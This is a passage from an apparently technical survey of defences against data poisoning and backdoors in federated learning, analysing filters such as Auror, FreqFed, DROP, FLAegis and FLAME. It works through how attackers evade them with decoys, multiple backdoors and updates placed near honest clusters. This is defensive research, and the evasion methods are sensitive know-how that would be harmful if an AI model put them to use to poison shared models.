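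Zhang and colleagues tested XMAM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with non-IID data (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$) and 20% of the clients in each round malicious. The backdoors used a pixel trigger, green cars or Southwest Airlines planes, and some attackers shrank their updates or trained them to stay close to the global model. In plots of 100 clients, shrunken malicious updates blended in with honest ones, but their outputs remained separate from those of honest updates. XMAM withstood about 45% malicious clients when they made no attempt to hide and about 30% when they shrank their updates. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail early in training, when honest clients differ most.

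XMAM loads each update as a model. The numbers in an update are usually tiny, so the signal from the input matrix shrinks at each layer and may almost vanish before it reaches the output. The last layer's biases don't pass through any other weights, so they could account for most of the output. XMAM may therefore be closer to a last-layer filter than it appears.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against XMAM. All the malicious clients send the global update plus a step of size $\lambda$ in a harmful direction, and the attacker reduces $\lambda$ until the filter accepts their updates. XMAM rejected the updates even at $\lambda = 10^{-10}$, where they are practically copies of the global update and do almost no harm, so the rejection can't have been a response to the harmful step. A stronger test would train a working backdoor while holding the ten output probabilities at honest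 values, which imposes very few constraints on a network with millions of parameters.

### Keeping only the low frequencies

*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) applies the discrete cosine transform to the weights before comparing them. This transform, also used in image compression, rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. Low frequencies capture gradual changes across the grid, and high frequencies capture changes between neighbouring entries. If an attacker adds 1 to each of four neighbouring weights, the whole change is in the lowest frequency. If the attacker instead adds (1, −1, 1, −1), about 85% of the change's squared length is in the highest frequency.

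The server applies the transform to each local model's weights and keeps the coefficients whose row and column numbers sum to at most half the matrix's size. For a large square matrix, this is about an eighth of them. It then clusters the resulting vectors with HDBSCAN on cosine distance and averages the models in the largest cluster.

With the standard scaling, the full transform preserves all distances and angles, so any benefit has to come from discarding some of the coefficients. Fereidooni and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the low-frequency ones: they hold most of the energy in a model's weights (the sum of their squares), and neural networks learn low frequencies before high ones. The second reason gives only weak support, because it concerns how smoothly a network's output varies with its input, not how its weights vary across a matrix. The order of neurons within a layer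 is arbitrary, and reordering them changes the frequencies of the weights without changing what the network computes. Clients' coefficients can still be compared, because every client starts from the same global model and so has its neurons in the same order.

Fereidooni and colleagues report that FreqFed stopped targeted and untargeted attacks with a negligible effect on accuracy. Their experiments cover image and graph classification, word prediction, network intrusion detection and speaker verification, with IID and non-IID data. They argue that the frequency components resist manipulation, but their threat model assumes the attacker fully knows the server's aggregation rule. Such an attacker could use constrain-and-scale to keep the low-frequency coefficients close to honest values and hide the attack in the other seven-eighths of the coefficients.

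### Attacks in the earlier layers

The factors $p_c - y_c$ also affect the rest of the network. The gradient that training passes back from the last layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,w_c.$$

For the 5 relabelled as a 3, this includes $0.7\,w_5 - 0.9\,w_3$. The earlier layers learn to give the image features that look less like a 5 and more like a 3. A malicious client could therefore freeze the last layer and train only the earlier ones on the flipped labels. An unchanged last layer might look suspicious, so the client could also train a second copy of the model on the correct labels and send that copy's last layer with the poisoned earlier ones. The server would then find nothing wrong when it compared last layers, though the two parts might not work as well together.

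A backdoor may need little change to the last layer. Once the earlier layers turn the trigger into features typical of the target class, the existing last layer predicts that class. As the target's probability approaches 1, its factor in the gradient approaches zero, so images with the trigger barely change the last layer's weights.

None of the three last-layer defences was tested against attackers that imitate an honest last layer. Jebreel and colleagues test only attackers that change labels and otherwise train as instructed, and they leave backdoors to future work. Yaldiz and colleagues test only inner-product manipulation. The FedGrad experiments include attackers that keep the whole model close to the global one, but these do not imitate an honest last layer. The server could compare more layers, but this would bring back some of the irrelevant variation that choosing one layer was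 meant to remove.

### Honest clients that lack a class

A client's missing classes can produce the same gradients as label flipping. Averaged over all of a client's images, the bias gradient for class $c$ is

$$\bar p_c - q_c,$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to the class and $q_c$ is the share of the client's images with that label.

A ten-class task might include three clients. The first is honest and has the same number of images from every class. The second has the same images but relabels its 5s as 3s. The third is honest but has no 5s and twice as many 3s. At the start of training, the model gives every class a probability of about 0.1. Later, if the attack hasn't yet succeeded, the model recognises most images correctly.

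| Client | Early: class 5 | Early: class 3 | Late: class 5 | Late: class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, equal classes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, 5s relabelled as 3s | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Honest, no 5s and extra 3s | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Early on, the bias gradients of the malicious client and the honest client without 5s are identical. Their weight gradients can still differ because images of 5s and 3s produce different features, but an untrained network may not distinguish the two digits well. Later, the honest client's gradients shrink while the malicious client's persist. Last-layer filters should therefore be least reliable in the first rounds on non-IID data. FedGrad partly allows for this by waiting a set number of rounds before using the class-sum clusters.

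When each client has only one class, Jebreel and colleagues instead have the server pick the two largest rows separately for each client and cluster the results with HDBSCAN. In their MNIST test, four of the ten clients with 7s relabelled them as 1s, and their gradients were close to those of honest clients with 1s. When two clusters have their largest gradient in the same class, the server rejects the smaller one. Jebreel and colleagues report no false positives, but the rule works only if there are fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class. The server also rejects any client that HDBSCAN leaves outside every cluster, so it would probably reject an honest client that was the only one with its class.

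Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the server choose between the two procedures by checking the signs of the bias gradients, which they expect to be negative for classes a client has and positive for classes it lacks. By the formula, this holds for a single image but not always for an average over many. If 5% of a client's images show the digit 5 and the model gives that class an average probability of 10%, the gradient is +0.05, so the client appears to have no images of that digit.

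| Representation | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer rows for two classes (Jebreel and colleagues) | Label flipping between one pair of classes, even in large networks | Flipping spread over many pairs; attacks through earlier layers |
| Last-layer gradient sums by class (FedGrad) | Attackers who train on similar poisoned data | Changes that cancel within a row; about a third of malicious updates when used alone |
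| Cosine between the last layers of the update and the global model (CosDefense) | Inner-product manipulation | Reversed or boosted versions of honest updates; attacks through earlier layers |
| Last-layer structure and outputs on random inputs (DeepSight) | Backdoors that alter the last layer or general behaviour | Backdoors that stay inactive without their trigger |
| Low-frequency coefficients of the weights (FreqFed) | Attacks that shift many neighbouring weights together | Changes confined to the discarded high frequencies |
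| Output of the update on a fixed matrix (XMAM) | Backdoor updates that the attacker has shrunk to look normal | Attackers who train to match the honest output; some attacks early in training |

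## K-means and other clustering with a fixed number of groups

K-means sorts vectors into $k$ groups, with $k$ chosen in advance. Filters usually set $k$ to two, which is meant to put honest updates in one group and malicious updates in the other.

### How k-means works

K-means starts with $k$ centres and repeats two steps. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. It stops when no vector changes group.

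Suppose five honest clients send the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for a single parameter, and two malicious clients send 1.4 and 1.6. The server places its two starting centres on the first two values.

| Pass | Centres | First group | Second group | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.73 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.74 |
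| 3 | 0.25 and 1.17 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.4, 1.6 | 0.12 |

The centres then move to 0.3 and 1.5, no value changes group, and the algorithm stops. The last column is the quantity that k-means tries to minimise, the sum of squared distances from each vector to the mean of its group:

$$J = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_c} \|x_i - \mu_c\|^2 .$$

Neither step can increase $J$, so the algorithm always stops, but it can stop at a poor division. The vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1) are best divided by pairing (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (3, 0) with (3, 1), which gives $J = 1$. If the centres start at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), k-means pairs (0, 0) with (3, 0) and (0, 1) with (3, 1), and stays there with $J = 9$. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest $J$.

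### Auror

Shen, Tople and Saxena, in *AUROR* (2016), used k-means to find clients that had flipped labels. Their clients send gradients, with random noise added for privacy. The server clusters the clients on one parameter at a time and combines the results by a vote:

1. For each parameter, it divides the clients into two clusters by their gradient values in the first ten epochs of training.
2. If the two centres are more than a threshold $\alpha$ apart, it keeps the parameter as an "indicative feature". It ignores all other parameters.
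3. For each indicative feature, it marks the clients in any cluster with fewer than half the clients as suspicious.
4. If a client is suspicious on more than $\tau = 50\%$ of the indicative features, the server treats it as malicious and retrains the global model without it.

The vote protects honest clients that are unusual in only a few parameters. In one MNIST run with 64 indicative features, two honest clients were placed in the smaller cluster three times each, far below the 33 times needed for exclusion.

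Shen and colleagues divided MNIST among 30 clients, and did the same with a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each malicious client filled its whole dataset with images of one class, relabelled as another. Auror found every malicious client when they made up 10% to 30% of the total. These are the results at 30%, with the MNIST figures without a defence averaged over all pairs of digits:

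| Task | Images given the attacker's label, no defence | Accuracy lost, no defence | Images given the attacker's label, Auror | Accuracy lost, Auror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96% | 24 points | under 5% | 3 points |
| Bicycle-crossing sign read as wild-animal sign | 79% | 9 points | 2% | 0 points |

The server examined every layer of the network, but all the indicative features came from the final layer. This is consistent with the argument for last-layer filters, used in later defences that compare that layer from the start.

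A client that trains only on mislabelled copies of one class is easy to spot, so Shen and colleagues also tested attackers that poisoned less of their data. With 20% of clients malicious and 5s relabelled as 3s, Auror caught every attacker that poisoned 18% of its data and none that poisoned 14%. The sudden change probably comes from the threshold $\alpha$. If no pair of cluster centres is more than $\alpha$ apart, Auror finds no indicative features and flags no clients. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack that escapes detection this way is too weak to matter, but the model still read 34% of 5s as 3s.

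The threshold also has to suit the data. Shen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.02$ for MNIST and 0.0045 for traffic signs. The right value depends on how far apart honest clients' gradients normally are, which the server can't measure directly because it has no access to the clients' data.

Auror assumes that honest clients' gradients have similar distributions, which is plausible when all clients hold a similar mix of classes. Clients that lack a class have different last-layer gradients, so Auror could label a parameter as indicative even when there is no attacker.

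### Three ways that two clusters fail

With no attacker in the round, k-means still returns two clusters. For the five honest values alone, the best division is {0.1, 0.2} and {0.3, 0.4, 0.5}, or its mirror image. $J$ falls from 0.10 for a single group to 0.025, but this isn't evidence of two distinct groups, because values spread evenly over any range give the same fourfold drop. A server that always rejects the smaller cluster would discard two of the five honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues make this criticism of two-way clustering, including Auror, in the FLAME paper. Auror's $\alpha$ partly guards against the problem, because Auror ignores divisions whose centres are close together.

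An attacker can also inject several backdoors at once. Suppose two more malicious clients join the original seven and send −0.6 and −0.5. The updates now form three groups, but k-means still divides them into two clusters. The best division puts 1.4 and 1.6 in one cluster and everything else in the other, so the server rejects one backdoor and accepts the other. The average of the accepted updates is 0.06, compared with 0.3 for the honest clients alone.

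Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the pigeonhole principle: if there are at least as many backdoors as clusters, one is likely to share a cluster with honest updates. Strictly, the principle guarantees only that two of the groups share a cluster, and these could both be malicious. The cost of merging groups decides which. Joining groups of $a$ and $b$ vectors whose centres are a distance $d$ apart raises $J$ by

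$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,d^2 .$$

Suppose there are $h$ honest clients and two malicious groups of $m$ clients each, with a different backdoor in each malicious group. All three groups are tight. The malicious groups lie at distance $D$ from the honest centre in perpendicular directions, so they are $\sqrt2\,D$ apart. Merging the two malicious groups increases the within-cluster sum of squares by $\frac{m}{2} \cdot 2D^2 = mD^2$. Merging one of them with the honest group increases it by $\frac{hm}{h+m}D^2$, which is always less. The best two-way division therefore always leaves one backdoor among the honest updates, however large the honest majority. With more clusters, the attacker can achieve the same result by using more backdoors.

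An attacker can evade the filter even more easily with a decoy. If one extra malicious client joins the original seven and sends 20, the best division into two clusters puts 20 alone in one. The server rejects it and accepts the malicious 1.4 and 1.6 with the honest updates, which moves the average from 0.3 to 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues show a similar case in which one group of clients injects a backdoor while another sends random models. Auror's vote wouldn't help if the decoy sent extreme values for every last-layer parameter, because the decoy would then be the only suspicious client for each parameter.

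The server could limit the length of updates before clustering, or remove the outlying cluster and run k-means again. A second run would expose 1.4 and 1.6, but a third would split the honest clients, so the server needs a rule for when to stop.

### Auror against a hidden backdoor

Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented Auror and tested it against constrain-and-scale, an attack in which attackers train their updates to look normal. They ran the tests on word prediction with Reddit posts, image classification with CIFAR-10, and detection of attacks in the network traffic of household devices.

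| Task | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, Auror | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, Auror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 100% | 100% | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 100% | 89.8% | 26.1% |
| Device traffic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |

Auror caught no malicious updates on any of the three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such failures to its assumption that data is IID. That may be right for Reddit, where each client is a different user, but they describe their CIFAR-10 clients as highly IID, and Auror did worst there. The attack is more likely the reason, because Auror ignores any parameter on which malicious and honest updates are close together.

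The collapse in main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that defences like Auror make attacks stronger by removing honest updates and leaving malicious ones. But with 20% of clients malicious, the paper's detection figures imply that at least 78% of the updates Auror accepted were honest, compared with 80% with no filter. That difference is too small to explain a 64-point drop, so the cause may be the reimplementation or its settings.

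### Ward linkage in DROP

Agglomerative clustering starts with each update as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) measures closeness by Ward linkage, which is the quantity given above, $\frac{ab}{a+b}d^2$. It stops at two clusters and treats the smaller as suspicious.

The DROP paper gives three reasons for using hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage instead of k-means: it has no random starting centres, is less sensitive to outliers and doesn't need a preset number of clusters. The first reason is sound, but the last doesn't apply because DROP always stops at two clusters. Ward linkage also adds up the same squared distances as k-means, so it has the same weaknesses. In the decoy example, merging the honest group with the two attackers adds 2.1 to the sum of squared distances, while merging the attackers with the decoy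 adds 228, so the decoy again ends up alone.

DROP also keeps a penalty score for each client, which rises each time the client lands in the suspicious cluster and falls otherwise. The server excludes clients with a positive score, then trains a clean copy of the global model to reproduce the average outputs of the accepted models on synthetic images. A lighter version, DROPlet, omits this training step, so its results are a closer measure of what the clustering achieves.

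Syros and colleagues used a backdoor that affects only one class, such as planes labelled as horses when a trigger is present. On IID CIFAR-10 data with 20% of clients malicious, backdoor accuracy depended on how much of their data the attackers poisoned:

| Data poisoned | No defence | DROPlet | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 85.5% | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 96.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

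Clustering fails abruptly below a certain poisoning rate, as it did with Auror. The synthetic-image step prevents this failure, but it lowers main-task accuracy from about 87% to 76%.

The same experiments suggest that splitting updates into clusters does little damage when all clients are honest and hold similar data. DROPlet looks for a suspicious cluster in every round, but with no attack it still reached 87.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.6% for plain averaging.

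DROPlet failed on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, when honest clients' data differed only slightly. With 1.25% of the data poisoned, backdoor accuracy under DROPlet was 1.5% on IID data but 86% at a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 100, which is close to an even split. Full DROP kept backdoor accuracy to 1.8% at that $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10 at the same setting, full DROP also failed, with a backdoor accuracy of 80.6%.

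The penalty score is meant for rounds in which random selection produces a malicious majority. Syros and colleagues estimate that this occurs in about a third of rounds when the server draws 20 clients from a pool of 100, 40 of them malicious. The true figure is about 10%. Their formula, presented as a lower bound, rises towards 100% as more clients take part, whereas the actual probability falls.

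None of the seven defences compared with DROP relies on k-means, so the results don't show whether Ward linkage separates updates better than k-means does.

### Choosing the number of clusters

A server can instead estimate the number of clusters from the updates. It can't do this by minimizing $J$ alone, because $J$ keeps falling as $k$ grows and reaches zero when every update has its own cluster.

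The gap statistic compares the fall in $J$ with what would happen in data that has no clusters. The server generates several sets of random vectors, spread evenly over the range of the real ones, and clusters them too. For each $k$ it computes

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \overline{\log J_k^{\text{random}}} - \log J_k ,$$

where the bar denotes the average over the random sets. It picks the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for the variation between random sets. Since $k$ can be 1, this also tests whether the round should be split at all.

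Splitting evenly spread values into two clusters divides $J$ by about four. Splitting the five honest values has a similar effect, so the test would probably report one cluster. With 1.4 and 1.6 added, however, a split divides $J$ by 18. The test can also work when the decoy, 20, is included, because going from two clusters to three again divides $J$ by 18, compared with a little over two for evenly spread values.

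The silhouette score measures how well each update fits its cluster. If $a_i$ is the average distance from update $i$ to the others in its cluster, and $b_i$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster, then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} .$$

Scores near 1 mean a good fit, and scores near 0 mean that the update could belong to either cluster. The server averages the scores for each $k$ and picks the $k$ with the highest average. Computing $b_i$ requires a second cluster, so the score is undefined for $k = 1$. To test for one cluster, the server has to set a cutoff and treat all the updates as one cluster if the best average is below it.

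| Values | Clusters | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 2 | 0.47 |
| Five honest, two malicious | 2 | 0.83 |
| Five honest, two malicious, one decoy | 2 | 0.84 |
| Five honest, two malicious, one decoy | 3 | 0.73 |

A cutoff between 0.47 and 0.83 would work for the first two rows. The score fails with the decoy because it is best at two clusters, which leaves the real attackers grouped with the honest clients.

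A cutoff that works for one kind of update may fail for another. In MUDGUARD's small backdoor experiment, only the malicious updates formed a tight group. Based on the cosine distances in that experiment, honest clients would score about 0.18 and malicious ones nearly 1, for an average of 0.51. Because a cluster of one scores zero by convention, the average would drop to about 0.16 with only one malicious client, well below the 0.47 of the attack-free example.

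Both tests also depend on the malicious updates forming a visible group. If these updates are close enough to the honest ones, the server finds one cluster and accepts every update. If honest clients form several groups, the server can't tell from a correct count of the groups whether any of them is malicious.

### FLAegis and the test for one cluster

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) accepts every client unless it finds more than one cluster. The server replaces each weight with one of 45 symbols according to its size, which is meant to exaggerate differences between clients, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients. It then applies spectral clustering, which can infer the number of groups, though the published algorithm doesn't give the criterion for this number. If there is more than one group, the server runs k-means with two clusters and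 rejects the smaller. A robust averaging rule then limits the effect of any remaining attackers.

They tested it on handwritten characters from 50 clients with non-IID data. Detection accuracy here is the share of all clients, honest or malicious, that the server classified correctly:

| Attack | No attackers | 10% malicious | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
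| Min-max: the largest harmful shift that stays within the normal spread | 77% | 73% | 97% | 97% |
| Mimic: all attackers copy one unusual honest client | 81% | 94% | 87% | 82% |

Across all six attack settings, the runs with no attackers scored between 76% and 82%, so the server rejected roughly a fifth of honest clients. The smaller cluster can hold at most half of the clients, so the test must have wrongly found more than one group in at least a third of rounds. The damage was again small, with the final model reaching 83% to 84% accuracy, against 84.5% for plain averaging.

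The 73% for min-max is below the 90% that accepting every client would have scored. The averaging rule provided most of the protection against the mimic attack. With 40% of clients malicious, the model's accuracy was 82% under that rule and 59% when the server used a plain mean after filtering.

FLAegis uses the estimated number of clusters only to decide whether to filter. Even if it finds three groups, such as honest clients and two backdoors, it divides the clients into two clusters, so one backdoor can remain with the honest updates. According to Mármol Campos and colleagues, FLDetector, an earlier defence that predicts each client's next update and looks for large errors, works the same way. It uses the gap statistic to check for more than one cluster, then runs k-means with two clusters.

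## How density-based clustering groups updates

Density-based clustering groups updates that lie close together and leaves isolated updates outside every cluster. It needs no preset number of clusters, unlike k-means, in which a single decoy update can occupy one cluster and leave the real attackers grouped with the honest clients.

### DBSCAN and its radius

DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point is a core point if at least that many points, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. These links can form a long chain, so two points in the same cluster can be far apart. A point with too few neighbours to be a core point can still join a cluster as a border point if it lies within the radius of a core point. All other points stay unassigned, and most software labels them −1.

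In this example, a round has seven honest clients, H1 to H7, and three malicious ones, M1 to M3. All ten updates lie in one plane, which keeps the arithmetic short because a single angle describes the direction of each.

| Client | Angle | Cosine distance to the next client |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0° | 0.015 |
| H2 | 10° | 0.010 |
| H3 | 18° | 0.022 |
| H4 | 30° | 0.030 |
| H5 | 44° | 0.039 |
| H6 | 60° | 0.060 |
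| H7 | 80° | 0.500 |
| M1 | 140° | 0.004 |
| M2 | 145° | 0.005 |
| M3 | 151° | – |

With a radius of 0.05 and a minimum of three points, H1 to H5 are core points. H6 has only H5 within the radius, so it joins the cluster as a border point. H7 has no other points within the radius and stays unassigned. The malicious clients form a second cluster. A radius of 0.07 brings H7 into the honest cluster, and any larger radius below 0.5 gives the same result.

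The right range for the radius changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates became shorter in later rounds. As updates get shorter, the Euclidean distances between them shrink in proportion. If honest updates start 1.0 apart and malicious ones 3.0 away from them, a radius of 2.0 separates the two groups. Once all the updates are half as long, the malicious ones are only 1.5 away and join the honest cluster. A radius of 0.75 would suit these later rounds, but in the first rounds it would leave every honest update unassigned.

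Cosine distances between whole models shrink even faster, roughly in proportion to the square of the updates' length. Cosine distances between updates may grow, because honest updates can become less alike. A radius that suits the first round can therefore be too large or too small later, depending on what the server compares.

### HDBSCAN's hierarchy

HDBSCAN, developed by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, considers every radius at once. The documentation of hdbscan, the Python library whose implementation FLAME follows, divides the method into five steps:

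1. Measure density. The core distance of a point, $\text{core}_k(a)$, is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The setting for $k$ is called `min_samples`. The algorithm replaces the distance $d(a,b)$ between two points with the mutual reachability distance,

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\},$$

which pushes points in sparse regions away from everything else.

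2. Build a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total distance. Ten clients need nine links. In the example, each client links to the next one in the table.
3. Add the links back from shortest to longest, merging groups along the way. This gives a hierarchy that runs from single points to one group containing everything.
4. Condense the hierarchy, using a minimum cluster size. Going down from the top, a split creates two new clusters only if both sides reach the minimum size. If just one side does, it keeps the identity of the original cluster, and the points on the other side drop out.
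5. Select the clusters that persist longest as the distance shrinks.

The last step measures persistence with $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$. A cluster appears at $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$, and point $p$ leaves it at $\lambda_p$. The cluster's stability is

$$\sum_{p} (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}}).$$

The algorithm keeps a cluster if its stability is greater than the combined stability of the clusters it splits into. Otherwise it keeps the smaller ones.

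Cutting HDBSCAN's hierarchy at a single distance gives nearly the same clusters as DBSCAN with that radius. But HDBSCAN can cut at different distances in different parts of the hierarchy, so it can find a tight cluster and a loose one in the same round.

For the ten clients, with $k = 1$, the merges are:

| Distance | Merge | Size of the new group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | M1 and M2 | 2 |
| 0.005 | M3 joins M1 and M2 | 3 |
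| 0.010 | H2 and H3 | 2 |
| 0.015 | H1 joins H2 and H3 | 3 |
| 0.022 | H4 joins the honest group | 4 |
| 0.030 | H5 joins | 5 |
| 0.039 | H6 joins | 6 |
| 0.060 | H7 joins | 7 |
| 0.500 | The honest and malicious groups merge | 10 |

With a minimum cluster size of three, the top split creates two true clusters, one for the seven honest clients and one for the three malicious ones. Calculated from unrounded distances, the stability of the honest cluster is about 305 and that of the malicious cluster is about 542, although the malicious cluster has fewer than half as many members. The server should therefore not treat high stability as a sign that a cluster is honest.

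### The majority-size setting

FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2 + 1$, which is six for ten clients, and `min_samples` to 1. With `min_samples` at 1, the first of the five steps has no effect. A client's core distance is then no greater than its distance to any other client, so the mutual reachability distance equals the ordinary distance. Leaving `min_samples` unset does not have this effect, because hdbscan's *API Reference* gives the minimum cluster size as its default.

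Requiring a cluster to contain a majority of clients means that at most one cluster can exist, since ten clients can't form two separate groups of six. Nguyen and colleagues chose this minimum so that several backdoors, or a backdoor and a decoy, would all end up outside the cluster, however many groups they formed. It also stops the server from accepting a small, tight group of attackers.

The example's hierarchy starts with a cluster of ten updates, which loses M1, M2 and M3 at 0.500 and H7 at 0.060. At 0.039, the remaining six split into groups of five and one. The cluster ends there because neither group is large enough to continue as a cluster.

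The server's result depends on HDBSCAN's `allow_single_cluster` option. It is off by default, and according to the hdbscan documentation, the method of selecting clusters can be biased towards the top cluster in the hierarchy, which contains all the data. At FLAME's setting, there is no other cluster to select. With the option off, the code that condenses and labels the hierarchy in scikit-learn, another Python library, gives all ten clients the label −1 (*_tree.pyx*). The server would reject every client, whether or not there was an attack, and have no updates to average. Nguyen and colleagues list the two sizes in their account of HDBSCAN but not this option, so a reimplementation that copied only those two numbers would fail in every round.

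With the option on, the server still accepts only part of the cluster. The scikit-learn code labels only the points that stay until the cluster ends, which are the members of the first group to reach the minimum size. In the example these are H1 to H6, so the server rejects all three malicious clients but also H7, a false-positive rate of one in seven.

The result is the same as running DBSCAN with a minimum of one neighbour and the smallest radius that puts a majority of updates in one cluster. FLAME's encrypted version similarly substitutes DBSCAN, with a binary search for the radius, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this barely reduced accuracy.

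If five honest and five malicious clients form two tight groups, neither group reaches the minimum size of six until the two merge into a single group of ten. Nguyen and colleagues report that in their own tests, FLAME accepted every model when exactly half the clients were malicious.

They describe the final selection differently from the library code, though. In their account, every group of at least $n/2 + 1$ clients is a candidate, and the algorithm picks the one with the best stability, which depends on the group's size and the distance at which it formed. The example has candidates of six, seven and ten clients. They don't give a formula for stability, but a natural one would multiply a group's size by the range of $\lambda$ over which it exists. The scores would then be 55, 102 and 20, and the server would accept all seven honest clients. The library never compares these groups, because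 the condensing step has already turned them into a single cluster.

### A round with no attackers

If three honest clients replace the malicious ones, with H8 at 102°, H9 at 126° and H10 at 152°, the new links have distances of 0.073, 0.086 and 0.101, so these clients join the group one at a time after H7. The first group to reach six members is still H1 to H6, and the server rejects four of the ten honest clients.

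The table compares this with other settings. If scikit-learn finds only one cluster, setting the distance threshold `cluster_selection_epsilon` makes the server keep every client that joined at or below that distance.

| Rule | Accepted, three attackers | Accepted, no attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size 6, single cluster not allowed | Nobody | Nobody |
| Minimum size 6, single cluster allowed | H1–H6 | H1–H6 |
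| Same, with `cluster_selection_epsilon` at 0.1 | H1–H7 | H1–H9 |
| Candidates scored by size and range of λ | H1–H7 | H1–H10 |
| Minimum size 3, single cluster allowed, largest cluster kept | H1–H7 | H1–H3 |

The threshold rescues most of the honest clients, but it is a fixed radius again and would need adjusting as distances change.

With 100 clients and a minimum size of 51, the library's rule can reject up to 49 honest clients in a round without an attack, though it rejects nobody if two groups of 50 merge last. According to the hdbscan documentation, splits in such hierarchies often separate just one or two points from a large group. A server using this rule would therefore usually accept only slightly more than half the clients. That would fit FLAME's result on Reddit, where the filter accepted no malicious updates but almost four in five of those it rejected were honest. FLAME's setting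 can therefore have the same fault that Nguyen and colleagues criticise in two-way clustering.

### Attackers at the edge of the honest group

The majority rule protects against a separate malicious group, but not against one that joins the honest group early. If the three attackers keep their spacing but move to −13°, −18° and −24°, on the other side of H1, the nearest one is 0.026 from H1, closer than H5 is to H4. The group of H1 to H4 therefore merges with the three attackers before H5 joins, and the resulting group of seven is the first with at least six members. The server accepts all three attackers and rejects H5, H6 and H7.

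H5 points only 10 degrees away from the average honest direction, while the attackers point 47 to 58 degrees away. The rule still rejects H5 because it depends on the gaps between neighbours, not on distance from the centre.

According to the hdbscan documentation, a single stray point can join two groups when clusters merge through their nearest points. Core distances are meant to make this less likely, but setting `min_samples` to 1 removes that protection. Nguyen and colleagues tested attackers who each poisoned a different share of their data, between 5% and 20%, to close the gap between groups, and the filter alone caught none of them.

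### Clustering a single similarity score

In *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025) apply HDBSCAN to one number per client, the cosine similarity between its local model and the global model. The server keeps the cluster with the highest average similarity, even if it is not the largest. It then selects the models closest to that cluster's median, averages them, and trains the averaged model to reproduce the selected models' combined outputs on unlabelled data.

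Because the filter chooses by similarity, it doesn't need an honest majority. Alharbi and colleagues tested the complete defence with 30 clients, up to 60% of them malicious, against five backdoor attacks on non-IID image data. They report main-task accuracy above 80% and backdoor accuracy below 17%. Removing the median step noticeably weakened the defence when 40% of clients were malicious, so the clustering alone doesn't account for these results.

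A single similarity score discards most of the information about direction. Two updates of equal length at right angles to the global model get the same score, even if they are exact opposites. Clients that barely change the model also get high scores. A client that returns the global model unchanged scores 1, the maximum, so attackers could shrink their updates until they formed the highest-scoring cluster. Each malicious update would then do little damage, but the server would have excluded the honest updates that normally dilute it.

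The minimum cluster size determines how many attackers this would take. Alharbi and colleagues set it to

$$Q = \max(2,\ \lceil 0.2N - r \rceil),$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $r$ is the round, counting from zero. With 30 clients, $Q$ starts at 6 and reaches 2 by round 4, where it stays. Two malicious clients with very similar scores could therefore form a cluster of their own for almost all of the training.

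They also compared this schedule with fixed sizes, in a test where 40% of clients were malicious. A fixed $Q$ of 2 led to high backdoor accuracy, which they attribute to small clusters that let malicious updates dominate. A fixed $Q$ of 20 excluded many honest clients and still let some attackers through. The schedule did best, but it differs from the fixed size of 2 only in the first four rounds. Either those rounds matter a lot, perhaps because an early backdoor is hard to remove, or something else differed between the runs.

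Mistakes in those first rounds could also persist. In the main version of the defence, the server doesn't send the new global model to clients it has rejected, so they continue training from their own models. An honest client rejected by mistake would tend to drift further from the global model, which would lower its similarity and make another rejection more likely. A second version sends rejected clients the global model with a little noise added, which should largely prevent this drift. Its accuracy was nearly the same as the main version's.

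## FLAME: density clustering combined with clipping and noise

Attackers can get past a density-based filter by placing their updates at the edge of the honest group, so FLAME combines its filter with clipping and noise. After clustering, the server shortens long updates and adds random noise to the average. Nguyen and colleagues, who presented FLAME at USENIX Security in 2022, designed the filter to remove only the most damaging malicious updates, and clipping and noise to counter the rest.

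### One round of FLAME

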